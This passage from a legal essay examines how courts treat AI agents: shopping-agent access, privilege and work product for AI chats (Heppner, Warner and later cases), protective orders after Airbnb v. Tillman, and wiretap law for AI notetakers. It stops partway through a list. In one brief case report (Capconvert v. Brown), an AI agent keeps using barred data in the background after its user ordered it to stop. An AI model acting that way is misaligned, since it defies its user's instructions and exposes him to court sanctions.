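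Neither test would require a shop to serve anyone's AI agent, so Amazon could keep blocking the Assistant and closing accounts. To prevent that, the law would have to give account holders a right to delegate. They could then appoint an AI agent to do anything they may do in their own accounts, and the shop could not refuse just because software was doing it. This right would override the shop's contracts, so it would probably take a statute. It should be limited to agents that have no more access than their users and do only what the user asked. The agent should also identify itself, as Amazon wanted the Assistant to do, and the shop should be able to block it if it proves insecure or a fraudster takes control of it.

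A legislature could instead let shops block AI agents but require them to justify it. If an agent identified itself and proved that a customer had sent it, the law would presume that the shop must admit it unless the shop had a good reason not to, such as evidence of fraud. Such proof is becoming practical, since Wu reports that payment networks have begun to authenticate the instructions a customer gives an AI agent. The presumption would not have helped Comet, which did not announce the Assistant, but it would give providers a reason to stop disguising their software. However, judges would have to decide which reasons are good, and a shop that wants to protect its advertising income can usually cite a security risk.

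Some companies are negotiating access in the meantime. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, now lets AI agents find products and pay through its own systems. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have published a standard that lets merchants sell through AI agents while remaining the seller of record. The AI agent then has permission from both the shop and the customer, which is enough even under *Power Ventures*. These arrangements don't help the homeowner if the shop that sold the tiles refuses to take part.

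## Asking an AI about one's own legal case: Heppner and Warner

The homeowner's last instruction to the AI agent was to turn the receipt, the article and the recording into notes for a lawyer. If the dispute with the builder reaches court, the builder's lawyer may ask to read those notes, and may argue that the homeowner gave up any right to keep them secret by typing them into another company's system. Unlike Amazon, the builder doesn't object to what the provider did and only wants to benefit from it.

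Two American judges ruled on this argument on the same day, 10 February 2026. A judge in New York let prosecutors read what a fraud defendant had written with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A judge in Detroit refused to let a company find out how a woman suing it had used ChatGPT.

### What the two protections cover

In a stage before trial called discovery, American litigants must normally hand over relevant documents the other side requests. Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are exceptions to that duty, and they exist for different reasons.

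Attorney-client privilege lets people speak frankly to their lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) takes its elements from an earlier appeals court decision. The communication must be between a client and an attorney, its purpose must be to obtain or give legal advice, and they must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so. The privilege covers what they said to each other but not the underlying facts, so the homeowner can't hide the tile receipt by emailing it to a lawyer.

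Work-product protection lets each side prepare for a lawsuit without the other side reading its drafts. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now governs it in civil cases. It covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation, or that someone else prepares for them. An opponent can still get ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the documents and no reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. Opinion work product, which reveals the opinions and theories of a lawyer or other representative, is much harder to get.

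If the homeowner forwards a lawyer's letter of advice to a friend, the privilege usually ends, because a client willing to tell a friend evidently didn't need secrecy to speak freely. Work-product protection exists to keep the homeowner's notes for trial from the builder, so letting the same friend read them wouldn't end it. That protection ends only if the homeowner discloses the notes to an adversary or in a way likely to put them in an adversary's hands. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, the Detroit ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) quotes a 1980 appeals court decision for the rule that voluntary disclosure to a third person generally waives the privilege but "should not suffice in itself" to waive work-product protection.

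### The accountant in the lawyer's office

Some outsiders can hear a client's secrets without ending the privilege. The leading case is *United States v. Kovel*, decided in 1961 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Louis Kovel was an accountant at a law firm that specialised in tax. A grand jury was investigating one of the firm's clients, and Kovel refused to answer questions about what the client had told him. The trial judge held him in contempt because he was not a lawyer.

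The appeals court set the contempt order aside. Judge Henry Friendly compared a complicated tax story to a foreign language. A client who speaks no English needs an interpreter to consult a lawyer, and the interpreter's presence doesn't make the conversation less private. An accountant who helps the lawyer understand the client's books does much the same job. The privilege applies only if the accountant's help is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation and the client is seeking the lawyer's advice rather than the accountant's.

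Friendly conceded that his line might look arbitrary. The privilege applies when a client brings an accountant to the lawyer's office, or when the lawyer sends the client to an accountant. But if the client talks to their own accountant first and later consults a lawyer on the same matter, the first conversation isn't privileged. A client who uses an AI to prepare for a lawyer has usually followed the same order, talking to the AI before consulting the lawyer.

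### United States v. Heppner

In October 2025, a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, an executive of GWG Holdings and several other companies, with defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had made them after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. The documents outlined a defense strategy and the arguments he might make on the facts and the law.

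His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged. They said Heppner had typed in information he had learned from them, created the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled.

Rakoff held that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege. First, Claude is not an attorney, and a discussion of legal issues between two people who aren't lawyers is not privileged. In his view, that alone settled the claim. He also considered the argument that typing into Claude resembles using a word processor, but this didn't help Heppner because using a word processor isn't privileged in itself either. The recognised privileges all require "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from the essay *Against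 an AI Privilege* by Ira Robbins.

The second problem was that users who had agreed to Anthropic's privacy policy could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Under the policy, the company collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used it for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. It could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena.

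Rakoff thought the last element, the purpose of the communication, was a closer call because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had done so on his own initiative, so the judge asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it said it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

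This ground adds little to the first. Even if Heppner had wanted Claude's advice, he would have lost because Claude is not a lawyer. The disclaimer is more useful against an argument Heppner did not make, that he reasonably but wrongly believed he was talking to a lawyer. Courts often protect clients who make that mistake, but no user could reasonably make it after reading Claude's answer.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner, because sending an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. The court added in a footnote that even if some of the information had been privileged when Heppner's lawyers gave it to him, he waived the privilege by disclosing it to Claude and its provider, as he would have by telling "any other third party".

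The work-product claim failed because Heppner wrote the documents on his own. Rakoff wrote that the doctrine in the Second Circuit protects the lawyer's thinking, so it covers material prepared by counsel or at counsel's request, or material that would reveal counsel's strategy. Heppner's lawyers admitted that the documents did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, though they affected it later. The law firm McGuireWoods called this part of the ruling surprising in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

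### Warner v. Gilbarco

Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and its affiliates for employment discrimination. Her lawyers had withdrawn, and she was representing herself with some help from ChatGPT. The defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

Patti denied the companies' motion for several reasons. They had filed it on 23 December, eighteen days after discovery closed. Patti also found that the material was irrelevant, or too marginal to justify the effort, and that it was protected as work product. A litigant without a lawyer may claim that protection for herself.

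The companies argued that Warner had waived that protection by using ChatGPT. The judge answered that a waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even though a company's staff may run them. He agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment, and told them that their preoccupation with her use of AI "needs to abate".

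In the same order, he refused to give Warner two internal investigation reports that the companies had prepared in anticipation of litigation. He observed that each side wanted to see the other's thought processes while shielding its own, and he gave neither side access.

### Where the rulings conflict

The two rulings don't conflict on attorney-client privilege. Warner had no attorney, and McGuireWoods notes that the Detroit judge did not address that privilege. Under one of the precedents he quoted, voluntary disclosure to a third party waives the privilege, which is what the New York judge held.

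The Supreme Court applied work-product protection to criminal cases in *United States v. Nobles* (1975), so the difference between criminal and civil cases matters less than how the government got the documents. A federal criminal rule protects documents "made by the defendant" from prosecutors' pretrial discovery. Heppner relied on that rule, but Rakoff held that it did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant. Heppner would have had a much better argument if prosecutors had requested the same documents in discovery.

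Legal commentary sometimes overstates the disagreement about waiver. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection, but the judge didn't hold that. He found that the documents were never work product, so there was no protection to waive, and his footnote on waiver concerns attorney-client privilege.

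The judges do disagree about whether a lawyer must be involved. The text of the civil rule protects documents prepared by a party, with no requirement that a lawyer order them. Another New York judge read it that way in *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case in which a woman withheld communications with a man who had been her lawyer and later became her husband. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih* because he thought this reading undermined the doctrine's purpose, which is to protect a lawyer's private preparation. His reasoning would apply equally to a civil litigant like the homeowner.

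The Detroit judge also treated the AI as a tool, while the New York judge treated its provider as a third party, at least when he discussed confidentiality. Warner would have won under either view, because even if OpenAI was an outsider that received her drafts, it was not her adversary and was unlikely to pass them to Gilbarco. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose, because if the provider counts as an outsider, telling it a secret may be enough to lose the privilege.

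### Parties who have lawyers but act alone

Courts soon had to choose between the two rulings. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers in the account of John Recchio, a defendant who represented himself. Justice Rhonda Fischer cancelled the subpoena on 4 June 2026. She found *Heppner* less persuasive than *Morgan v. V2X*, a March ruling from Colorado that protected a self-represented litigant's use of AI. Using an AI that runs on someone else's servers still carries a practical risk, because an opponent can ask the provider for material that the user refuses to hand over.

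A self-represented litigant is both the party and the advocate, so protecting the party's notes also protects the advocate's thinking. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* compares the early rulings and concludes that the critical distinction is whether the litigant has a lawyer, not whether the case is civil or criminal. The harder cases involve someone who has a lawyer but consults an AI without telling the lawyer.

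The Texas Business Court protected ChatGPT conversations by one of a company's principals on 3 June, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The principal was neither a lawyer nor representing himself, as Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* points out. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and held that most of them were work product under the broad Texas rule. He agreed with *Warner* that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, and expressly disagreed with *Heppner*. The company had to hand over the pages that did not qualify. The ruling is a short entry in the court's minutes and is not final, so The Texas Lawbook treats it as a signal of the court's approach rather than settled law.

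A Massachusetts judge ruled the other way less than two weeks later. Earl Wade Shealy Jr. was in a dispute over a $2 million promissory note for the sale of a petrol station in Boston. He sent the loan papers and a letter from the other side to his girlfriend, Debbi Fields. She put them into ChatGPT and emailed him a draft reply and other documents. His lawyer knew nothing about it. According to Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026), Fields testified that she had merely been "like a Xerox".

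Judge Debra Squires-Lee ordered Shealy to produce the documents. She held that a romantic partner's questions to an AI and the AI's answers are not work product "unless performed at the direction of counsel" (Berkman, 2026, *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*). She distinguished *Warner* and *Morgan* because Shealy had capable lawyers. Her decision covers only helpers like Fields, but Nixon Peabody reads it as suggesting, without deciding, that the same rule would apply to a party who used ChatGPT personally.

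The Massachusetts rule protects documents prepared "by or for" a party, and its list of a party's representatives includes an "agent". Fields prepared the documents for Shealy, at his request and for his use, so she fits both descriptions fairly well. Agency law does not require an agent to be paid. The judge thought that including a friend with no real connection to the litigation would expand the doctrine "without meaningful limitation". That is a reasonable worry about friends and relatives in general, but the rule already covers only documents prepared for litigation.

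Squires-Lee also used the tool reading against the user. She wrote that "AI is a tool, not a person" and concluded that nothing ChatGPT produced could disclose the opinions of an attorney or other representative. Nearly the same words had helped protect Warner's drafts in Detroit. Squires-Lee's conclusion is sound for an answer that repeats general law, but less so for one that follows a detailed prompt. If the homeowner asks an AI to draft a letter that avoids mentioning a late payment, both the prompt and the letter reveal what the homeowner is worried about.

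In October, a federal court in Florida took a position between these rulings. The Fontainebleau hotel sought material from a defendant who claimed all his communications with AI platforms were work product. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court held that a party can have work-product protection without acting on a lawyer's directions, but that the defendant had to claim it document by document, with evidence that he had prepared each one for litigation. This ruling is closer to the wording of the federal rule than *Heppner* is, and it gives a user's AI conversations no more secrecy than notes in a notebook.

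None of these decisions binds courts elsewhere. Baker Donelson counted at least eight in about four months, all from trial judges or magistrates, and found that no appeals court had reviewed any of them by mid-2026.

Some uses of AI get no protection even from sympathetic courts. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented plaintiff kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath, and claimed attorney-client privilege when they asked whether she was feeding it their questions. The court banned the practice and told her that the privilege requires an attorney. Expert witnesses must also reveal more than parties do, because the other side is entitled to test their methods. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered production of the prompts an expert had used to narrow down a large set of documents. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert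 Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a district judge's ruling that treats the prompts of an expert's team as part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts.

### Translators, email and cloud storage

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner had to lose but object to the court's reasoning about confidentiality. Law firms routinely keep privileged documents on other companies' servers. The American Bar Association's ethics opinions let lawyers send client information over the internet, and use generative AI, if they take reasonable care. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have privacy terms much like Anthropic's, so a court that applied *Heppner* literally could strip the privilege from anything a client wrote in an online word processor.

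They also cite courts that upheld privilege or privacy despite such terms. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that an employee who used her personal email on a work computer kept her privilege despite her employer's policy of monitoring internet traffic. The Second Circuit ruled in 2024 that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. The Google case concerned government searches, which have a different legal test, but the Second Circuit's decisions bind the judge in *Heppner*.

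The usual reply is that a chatbot is more like someone the client talks to. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* takes this view and defends *Heppner* on privilege. An email service carries a client's words to a lawyer and a cloud drive stores them, but a chatbot responds to them. On this view, asking Claude how to fight a fraud charge is like asking a well-informed friend, and conversations with friends aren't privileged.

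The reply is convincing on the first element, and Curl and Kshirsagar use the same comparison with a friend to explain why Heppner lost. But the argument doesn't work for confidentiality. A provider may store an uploaded file and a chat on the same system, with the same security and promises, and an answer from the software doesn't make the chat any easier for outsiders to read. One possible difference is that some providers train their models on chats, but it is still an open question whether a model's memorising a passage counts as disclosing it.

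The disagreement matters most when a client uses an AI to communicate with a lawyer. Suppose the homeowner speaks little English and uses an AI to translate a message asking a lawyer for legal advice. Only the message's confidentiality is in doubt. The homeowner could have used a human interpreter and kept the privilege under *Kovel*, but under the footnote in *Heppner*, using the AI discloses the message to its provider and loses the privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar estimate that a legal interpreter charges $50 to $150 an hour and a forensic accountant $300 to $500, so the people who lose the privilege will mostly be those who can't afford human help.

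They think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer, but he probably couldn't have. A Second Circuit decision he cites, *United States v. DeFonte* (2006), indicates that a client's private outline of what to tell a lawyer can be privileged if the client then discusses it with the lawyer. If Claude was only a tool, Heppner's documents were arguably such an outline. Rakoff answered that Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. That answer depends on treating the provider as an outsider who was free to pass them on.

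A better test would be whether the client took reasonable steps to keep the material secret, roughly as Curl and Kshirsagar propose. The provider's terms would still be relevant evidence. A human interpreter who reserved the right to repeat the conversation to regulators would be a poor choice for a confidential meeting. But few people read such terms and no consumer can negotiate them, so the terms alone shouldn't decide the matter.

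An English tribunal has taken a stricter view than the New York court. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a case about lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist, the immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal remarked that putting client documents into an open AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives legal privilege. It regarded closed tools as safe for tasks such as summarising. The tribunal was warning lawyers about their professional duties, and no opponent was asking to see the documents. Its remark also exaggerates how public the documents become, since the provider can read what a user types into ChatGPT but an opponent can't look it up on the internet.

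### An AI used on a lawyer's instructions

Heppner might have done better if his lawyers had told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, citing *Kovel*, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. Several law firms quickly took this as practical advice and now tell clients to let a lawyer direct any use of AI in a dispute.

The remark leaves two difficulties. First, software cannot be a legal agent, so only the provider could fill the role of Kovel the accountant, and it would have to accept the lawyer's instructions and keep the client's secrets. Second, *Kovel* still requires confidentiality. If Anthropic's consumer terms made Heppner's chats non-confidential, they would have done so no matter who suggested using Claude. A lawyer who tells a client to use an AI therefore needs to choose a product whose terms forbid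 the provider from training on the client's material or sharing it, as many business contracts do.

By that reasoning, the homeowner would be safest if the lawyer supplied the AI agent, or at least chose it and asked for the notes. National Law Review said the most important scenario, a represented party using business AI at a lawyer's direction, remained unresolved after *Heppner* and *Warner*. If the homeowner has already typed up the notes, the lawyer's later approval won't fix the problem, at least in a court that follows *Heppner*.

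### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has urged lawmakers to protect conversations with AI as the law protects conversations with a lawyer. Such a privilege would let people be honest with chatbots when they ask questions that they would take to a lawyer if they could afford one. Many people who now ask chatbots these questions don't realise that an opponent may read the answers.

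Robbins's objection, which the court adopted in *Heppner*, is that privileges belong to relationships with professionals who owe duties and can lose their licences. A chatbot owes the user no such duties. Every privilege also keeps evidence from the court, and conversations with an AI can be very good evidence, since users may describe what they did in detail. OpenAI has its own interest in a privilege, which would make users' conversations harder for its opponents in litigation to obtain. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to the company and that it keeps in the normal course of business.

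Federal courts could create a privilege for AI conversations without Congress, because the Federal Rules of Evidence let them develop the law of privilege case by case. The Supreme Court recognized a psychotherapist privilege this way in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), but it did so partly because all fifty states already had some form of that privilege. An AI privilege has no comparable support in state law.

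A legislature could meet much of Robbins's objection by making conversations privileged only if the provider promised not to train on them, disclose them voluntarily or use them for its own ends. Those promises would resemble the duties of confidentiality and loyalty that a legal agent owes, and a court could enforce them against the provider. The privilege would also need an exception for users who seek help with a crime or fraud, as attorney-client privilege has.

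Curl and Kshirsagar suggest a more modest change, in which bar associations would issue guidance on how lawyers can direct clients to use AI without losing the privilege, and lawyers would have to advise their clients accordingly. This would help the homeowner, who has a lawyer in mind from the start, but not a tenant who has no lawyer, expects no lawsuit, and asks a chatbot whether a lease is fair.

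## Giving an agent confidential court files: Airbnb v. Tillman

The notes about the tiles are the homeowner's own secrets, so the homeowner can decide whether to risk them. But if the homeowner sues the builder, the builder may have to hand over secrets too, such as its price lists or its settlements with other customers. Courts often attach conditions to such documents, and the homeowner can break those conditions by letting an AI agent read the documents.

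On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that a man defending himself against Airbnb had given confidential court files to an AI agent. The man had given the agent access to a folder on his own hard drive, and he argued that he had uploaded nothing.

### Who may see the other side's documents

A protective order limits what litigants may do with documents they receive in discovery. A judge may issue one for good cause under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

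The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas offers a typical form in its *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*. Each side marks its confidential documents, and the other side may use them only for the lawsuit. The form lists who may see them, starting with the parties, their lawyers, and the employees and agents of both. Experts, consultants and witnesses must first sign an undertaking, submitting to the court's jurisdiction and acknowledging that a violation may be contempt of court. Copying and document-processing companies may see the documents if a party hired them specifically for the lawsuit. When the case ends, the receiving party must return or destroy the documents.

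The undertaking is necessary because the court cannot order outsiders to obey a protective order. They have to agree to be bound.

An AI provider doesn't fit this list well. It has signed no undertaking, and subscribing to ChatGPT doesn't amount to hiring its provider specifically for one lawsuit. A litigant could argue that the provider is one of the party's "agents", who need not sign anything, but a judge would probably want better evidence that the provider had consented to that role than its standard terms of service.

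Courts have therefore started to write clauses about AI into protective orders. At least five federal district courts issued or analysed such clauses between 2025 and early 2026, according to Bush's *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (2026). But in *Litton v. Roblox*, a California judge refused in May to add one to his court's model order because his standing order already dealt with AI and confidentiality, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order* (2026).

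The Kansas court added an optional AI paragraph to its form at the end of 2025. A party that submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure three things:

1. It can delete all of the information from the tool when the lawsuit ends.
2. Nobody whom the order doesn't authorise can get at the information or the tool's results.
3. It uses the tool in a secure environment.

### What Tillman did

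Alan Tillman, the defendant in a trademark case, had no lawyer. He and Airbnb adopted the Kansas paragraph in March 2026 but made it stricter, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. A party that "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool first had to certify each of the three safeguards to the other side in writing.

Airbnb then gave him marketing data, settlement agreements, an expert's report and other confidential documents. In April, it emailed him a reminder of the procedure he had to follow before "uploading" them to an AI tool. He promised to comply.

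At his deposition in July, Tillman said that he had used ChatGPT to help draft nearly every document in the case. He insisted that the order covered only uploading and that "nothing has been uploaded", because Airbnb's files were on his own drive. When pressed, he acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report. In August, he explained that he kept all the case files in one local folder and let Codex, OpenAI's agent for working with files and code, open that folder when it did legal work for him. Codex ran through his ChatGPT account, which was on a business plan.

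Tillman had not certified anything beforehand. He later told Airbnb that he could erase the folder and the saved results, but that he "cannot independently certify" what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems.

Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland told Tillman in September that she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving Codex access to the documents was not submitting them. Her December order confirmed that it was. Tillman had asked her to rewrite the clause so that a local file would count as submitted only if an AI program intentionally selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed it. She found the change unnecessary and pointed out that he would have violated his proposed wording too.

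She permanently barred him from using any AI-enabled program on Airbnb's confidential material, set December deadlines for him to move the files out of his AI tools' reach, and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. But she refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with it. Either side may still object to the district judge.

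### What leaves the computer when an agent opens a file

Tillman was right that the files stayed on his drive, but their text did not necessarily stay there. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an article by one of OpenAI's engineers, describes the process that all versions of Codex share. If Tillman asked for a summary of the expert's report, it would have worked roughly like this:

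1. Codex, running on his computer, sends his request to OpenAI's servers. It adds its standing instructions, a list of the tools it can use and the name of the folder it is working in.
2. The AI model on those servers cannot open the file itself. It sends back a command for Codex to run, such as one that prints the file's contents.
3. Codex runs the command on Tillman's computer.
4. Codex adds the output, which is now the text of the report, to the conversation and sends it all to OpenAI's servers.
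5. The model writes the summary or asks for another file.

Each new request includes the conversation so far, so a follow-up question sends the report's text again. If the conversation gets too long, OpenAI's server replaces it with a shorter version. Part of that version is encrypted, so a user can't easily check which confidential details are still in it.

Tillman's problem was the transfer of the text itself, because a protective order limits who receives information. Perplexity received Amazon's pages in a similar way, as screenshots, but the hacking law is about who enters a computer. Calling Codex a mere tool would not have helped Tillman, since the order bound him and expressly covered tools.

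The ruling is harder to justify for files that Codex could have opened but didn't. Their text never left the computer, and in ordinary English a person who leaves a document within reach has not submitted it. The best argument for the judge's reading is that the clause required Tillman to certify the safeguards before submitting anything. Once he had given Codex the folder, it could open a file without his deciding that it should, so he could be sure of certifying in time only if he did so before granting access.

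Telling an agent to stop may not be enough either. *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) describes *Capconvert v. Brown*, a California trade-secret case in which a court temporarily barred a former employee from using his old employer's information or any AI agents built with it. He told his AI agent to stop working and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept using the data in the background. He said the software had done this, not him. The judge found that this distinction "rings hollow" and that he had violated the order. That order covered AI agents much more broadly than Tillman's did, but the case shows why moving the files is safer than telling the agent to ignore them.

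### A model that runs on the user's own machine

Codex doesn't have to use OpenAI's servers. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code Level* (Vaughan, 2026), logging in with a ChatGPT account sends requests to OpenAI, but a setting for openly available models sends them to a model on the user's own computer. The five steps are the same, except that in the fourth the text passes between two programs on the same machine.

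Using a local model would probably not have excused Tillman from certifying, because the clause applied to "any AI tool". But he could have made all three promises truthfully. He would have controlled every copy, nobody else would have received the text, and the tool would have been as secure as his computer, where the order already allowed him to keep the documents.

He would have to make sure that the whole agent ran locally, not only the model. Codex can also search the web and connect to outside services, and a search query can contain a sentence from a confidential report. Bolin notes that Codex's restrictions on its own commands do not apply to tools from those services.

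A court that only wanted to prevent disclosure could exempt local models from its AI clause. The ban on Tillman has no such exemption, perhaps because Airbnb could not easily have checked which model he was using.

### Morgan v. V2X

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) had to protect both Archie Morgan's work with AI and V2X's documents in one order. Morgan, who represented himself, was suing V2X, his former employer, for discrimination. Both sides seemed to be using AI. Morgan complained that V2X was withholding an insurance policy until he accepted limits on his use of AI, while its law firm kept its own proprietary system. V2X handed over the policy. It also asked the court to add an AI clause to the protective order and to make Morgan name his AI tool.

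Morgan objected that his choice of tool was work product. The judge agreed with him on the general principle, holding, like the judge in *Warner*, that a litigant without a lawyer can claim work-product protection and does not waive it by using an AI. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case about a man who had acted independently of his lawyer, whereas Morgan had no lawyer.

She also defended privacy more broadly. Like the critics of *Heppner*, she pointed out that people keep some privacy in emails stored on a company's servers. She thought the argument might be even stronger for AI, because chatbots invite people to confide in them. This part of her reasoning is weaker, because a chatbot's friendly manner explains why users believe a conversation is private but doesn't limit what the provider may do with the conversation.

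Morgan still had to name the tool within ten days. He had not explained how naming it would reveal his strategy, and because he appeared to have already put some of V2X's documents into an AI system, V2X was entitled to know where its documents had gone.

Each side had drafted an AI clause. The judge found Morgan's too weak, because it mainly required a "closed-circuit environment" and terms of service that did not allow training or human review. V2X's was better, but it looked as if V2X had written it to match its own contracts with AI companies. She wrote another. Nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract does three things:

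1. It forbids the provider to store or use the information to train or improve its model.
2. It forbids disclosure to third parties, except where the service cannot work without it. Those third parties must then accept duties at least as strict as the order's.
3. It gives the user the right to have the information deleted on request.

The user must also keep written proof of these terms.

A provider's access to Morgan's notes did not harm their protection, but its access to V2X's documents needed three contractual safeguards. This is because a protective order forbids disclosure to anyone it doesn't list, even if the disclosure is unlikely to reach an adversary. Morgan could also choose to trust a provider with his own notes, but he had no right to make that choice for V2X.

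Her Colorado clause is easier to comply with than Tillman's because a written promise from the provider is enough. Tillman had to certify that he could delete everything, but he could not see inside OpenAI's backup systems. No law firm can see inside them either, so firms rely on the provider's promise.

### Who can afford the required contract

Dominguez Braswell admitted that her clause would, for now, rule out using most if not all cheap and free AI tools with confidential documents, and that this "disadvantages pro se litigants" (people without lawyers). Suitable accounts may be sold only to organisations, or may cost more than they are likely to pay. Morgan could still use AI for anything that didn't involve V2X's confidential information, such as legal research.

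The providers' terms support her. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* promises not to train on customer data from the plan that Tillman said he had. That would meet one of the Colorado conditions, but the condition on deletion is harder to meet. OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists control over data retention as a benefit of the Enterprise and Edu plans, but not of the Business plan. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days. It offers zero retention for its coding agent only on its enterprise plan, and Anthropic staff must switch it on for each organisation.

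Another Kansas magistrate judge, Angel Mitchell of the federal district court, was less sympathetic to the argument about cost. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (2026), a proposed class action by people who lived near a chemical plant, she barred both sides from putting any discovery documents, even non-confidential ones, into "open" AI tools, which learn from what users submit. She allowed closed tools. The residents said the rule would raise their costs but gave no figures. Mitchell added that they had started the case knowing that class actions are expensive, and that the rule applied equally to everyone.

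Those answers may be fair to class-action lawyers, but not to someone like Tillman, who did not start the case and had no firm behind him. A company whose lawyers already have an enterprise contract can easily comply with a rule that applies equally to both sides.

The residents also pointed out that they could still post the same non-confidential documents on a public website. The judge replied that an AI tool could make the information available on a much larger scale and that nobody could get it back out. That matters if a company later discovers that it forgot to mark a document confidential. But a document is just as hard to recall from the internet, so it is odd to allow publication and forbid the AI tool. Her stronger reason was that companies would hand over fewer documents and black out more of them if opponents could feed everything into open tools.

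Courts can reduce the burden without giving up confidentiality. Dominguez Braswell warned both sides not to mark too many documents confidential, since each unnecessary mark prevents the litigant with cheaper tools from using them on that document. A judge could also make the wealthier side pay for a closed tool that both sides can use, at least when that side insists on the restriction.

The Colorado clause, read literally, forbids local models, even though one could be the cheapest solution for a self-represented litigant with a good enough computer. The clause allows an AI tool only if a contract restricts the provider. Someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home may have no such contract, because the provider never receives the documents.

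## Recording a conversation for one party: AI notetakers and wiretap law

A contract that forbids training, like the one Dominguez Braswell required for court files, can also determine whether an AI may legally listen to a phone call. The homeowner asked the AI agent to record the next call with the builder and take notes. Products that do this, called AI notetakers, usually stream the audio to the provider's servers, where an AI model transcribes and summarizes it. The builder may not know that another company is receiving the conversation.

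### Why a party cannot eavesdrop

Under the party exception, a person who takes part in a conversation does not count as eavesdropping on it. Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains the exception in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025) through two older California cases. In one of them, *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the defendant taped his own conversation with the plaintiff and later played the tape to other people. The court found no wiretapping, because people always know that the person they are talking to is listening, and "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation".

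In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman on the phone with her ex-husband had someone secretly listen in. The ex-husband sued the listener, and California's Supreme Court held that he had a valid claim. The court distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and relaying it as it happens to "an unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

*Ribas* counts against the argument that a user's permission passes to a helper. The woman was free to hear the call and had asked the listener to hear it too, much as the Maryland co-operative had asked its contractor to cut the trees, but her right did not cover the listener. In the terms of section 345 of the old Restatements, a party to a Californian phone call is not "privileged to have an agent" listen secretly. The provider of a notetaker therefore gains little by calling itself the user's legal agent.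 It does better to argue that only the user listened and that its software was the tape recorder.

### One party's consent or everyone's

The federal Wiretap Act requires only one party's consent, so the homeowner can consent to their own notetaker unless the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort. Most states have a similar rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists nine states that require everyone's consent, including California, Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania, and federal law does not override them. European data protection law instead starts by treating the builder's voice as the builder's personal data.

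Most of the lawsuits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Its section 631, on wiretapping, forbids four things:

1. Tapping a telephone line without authority.
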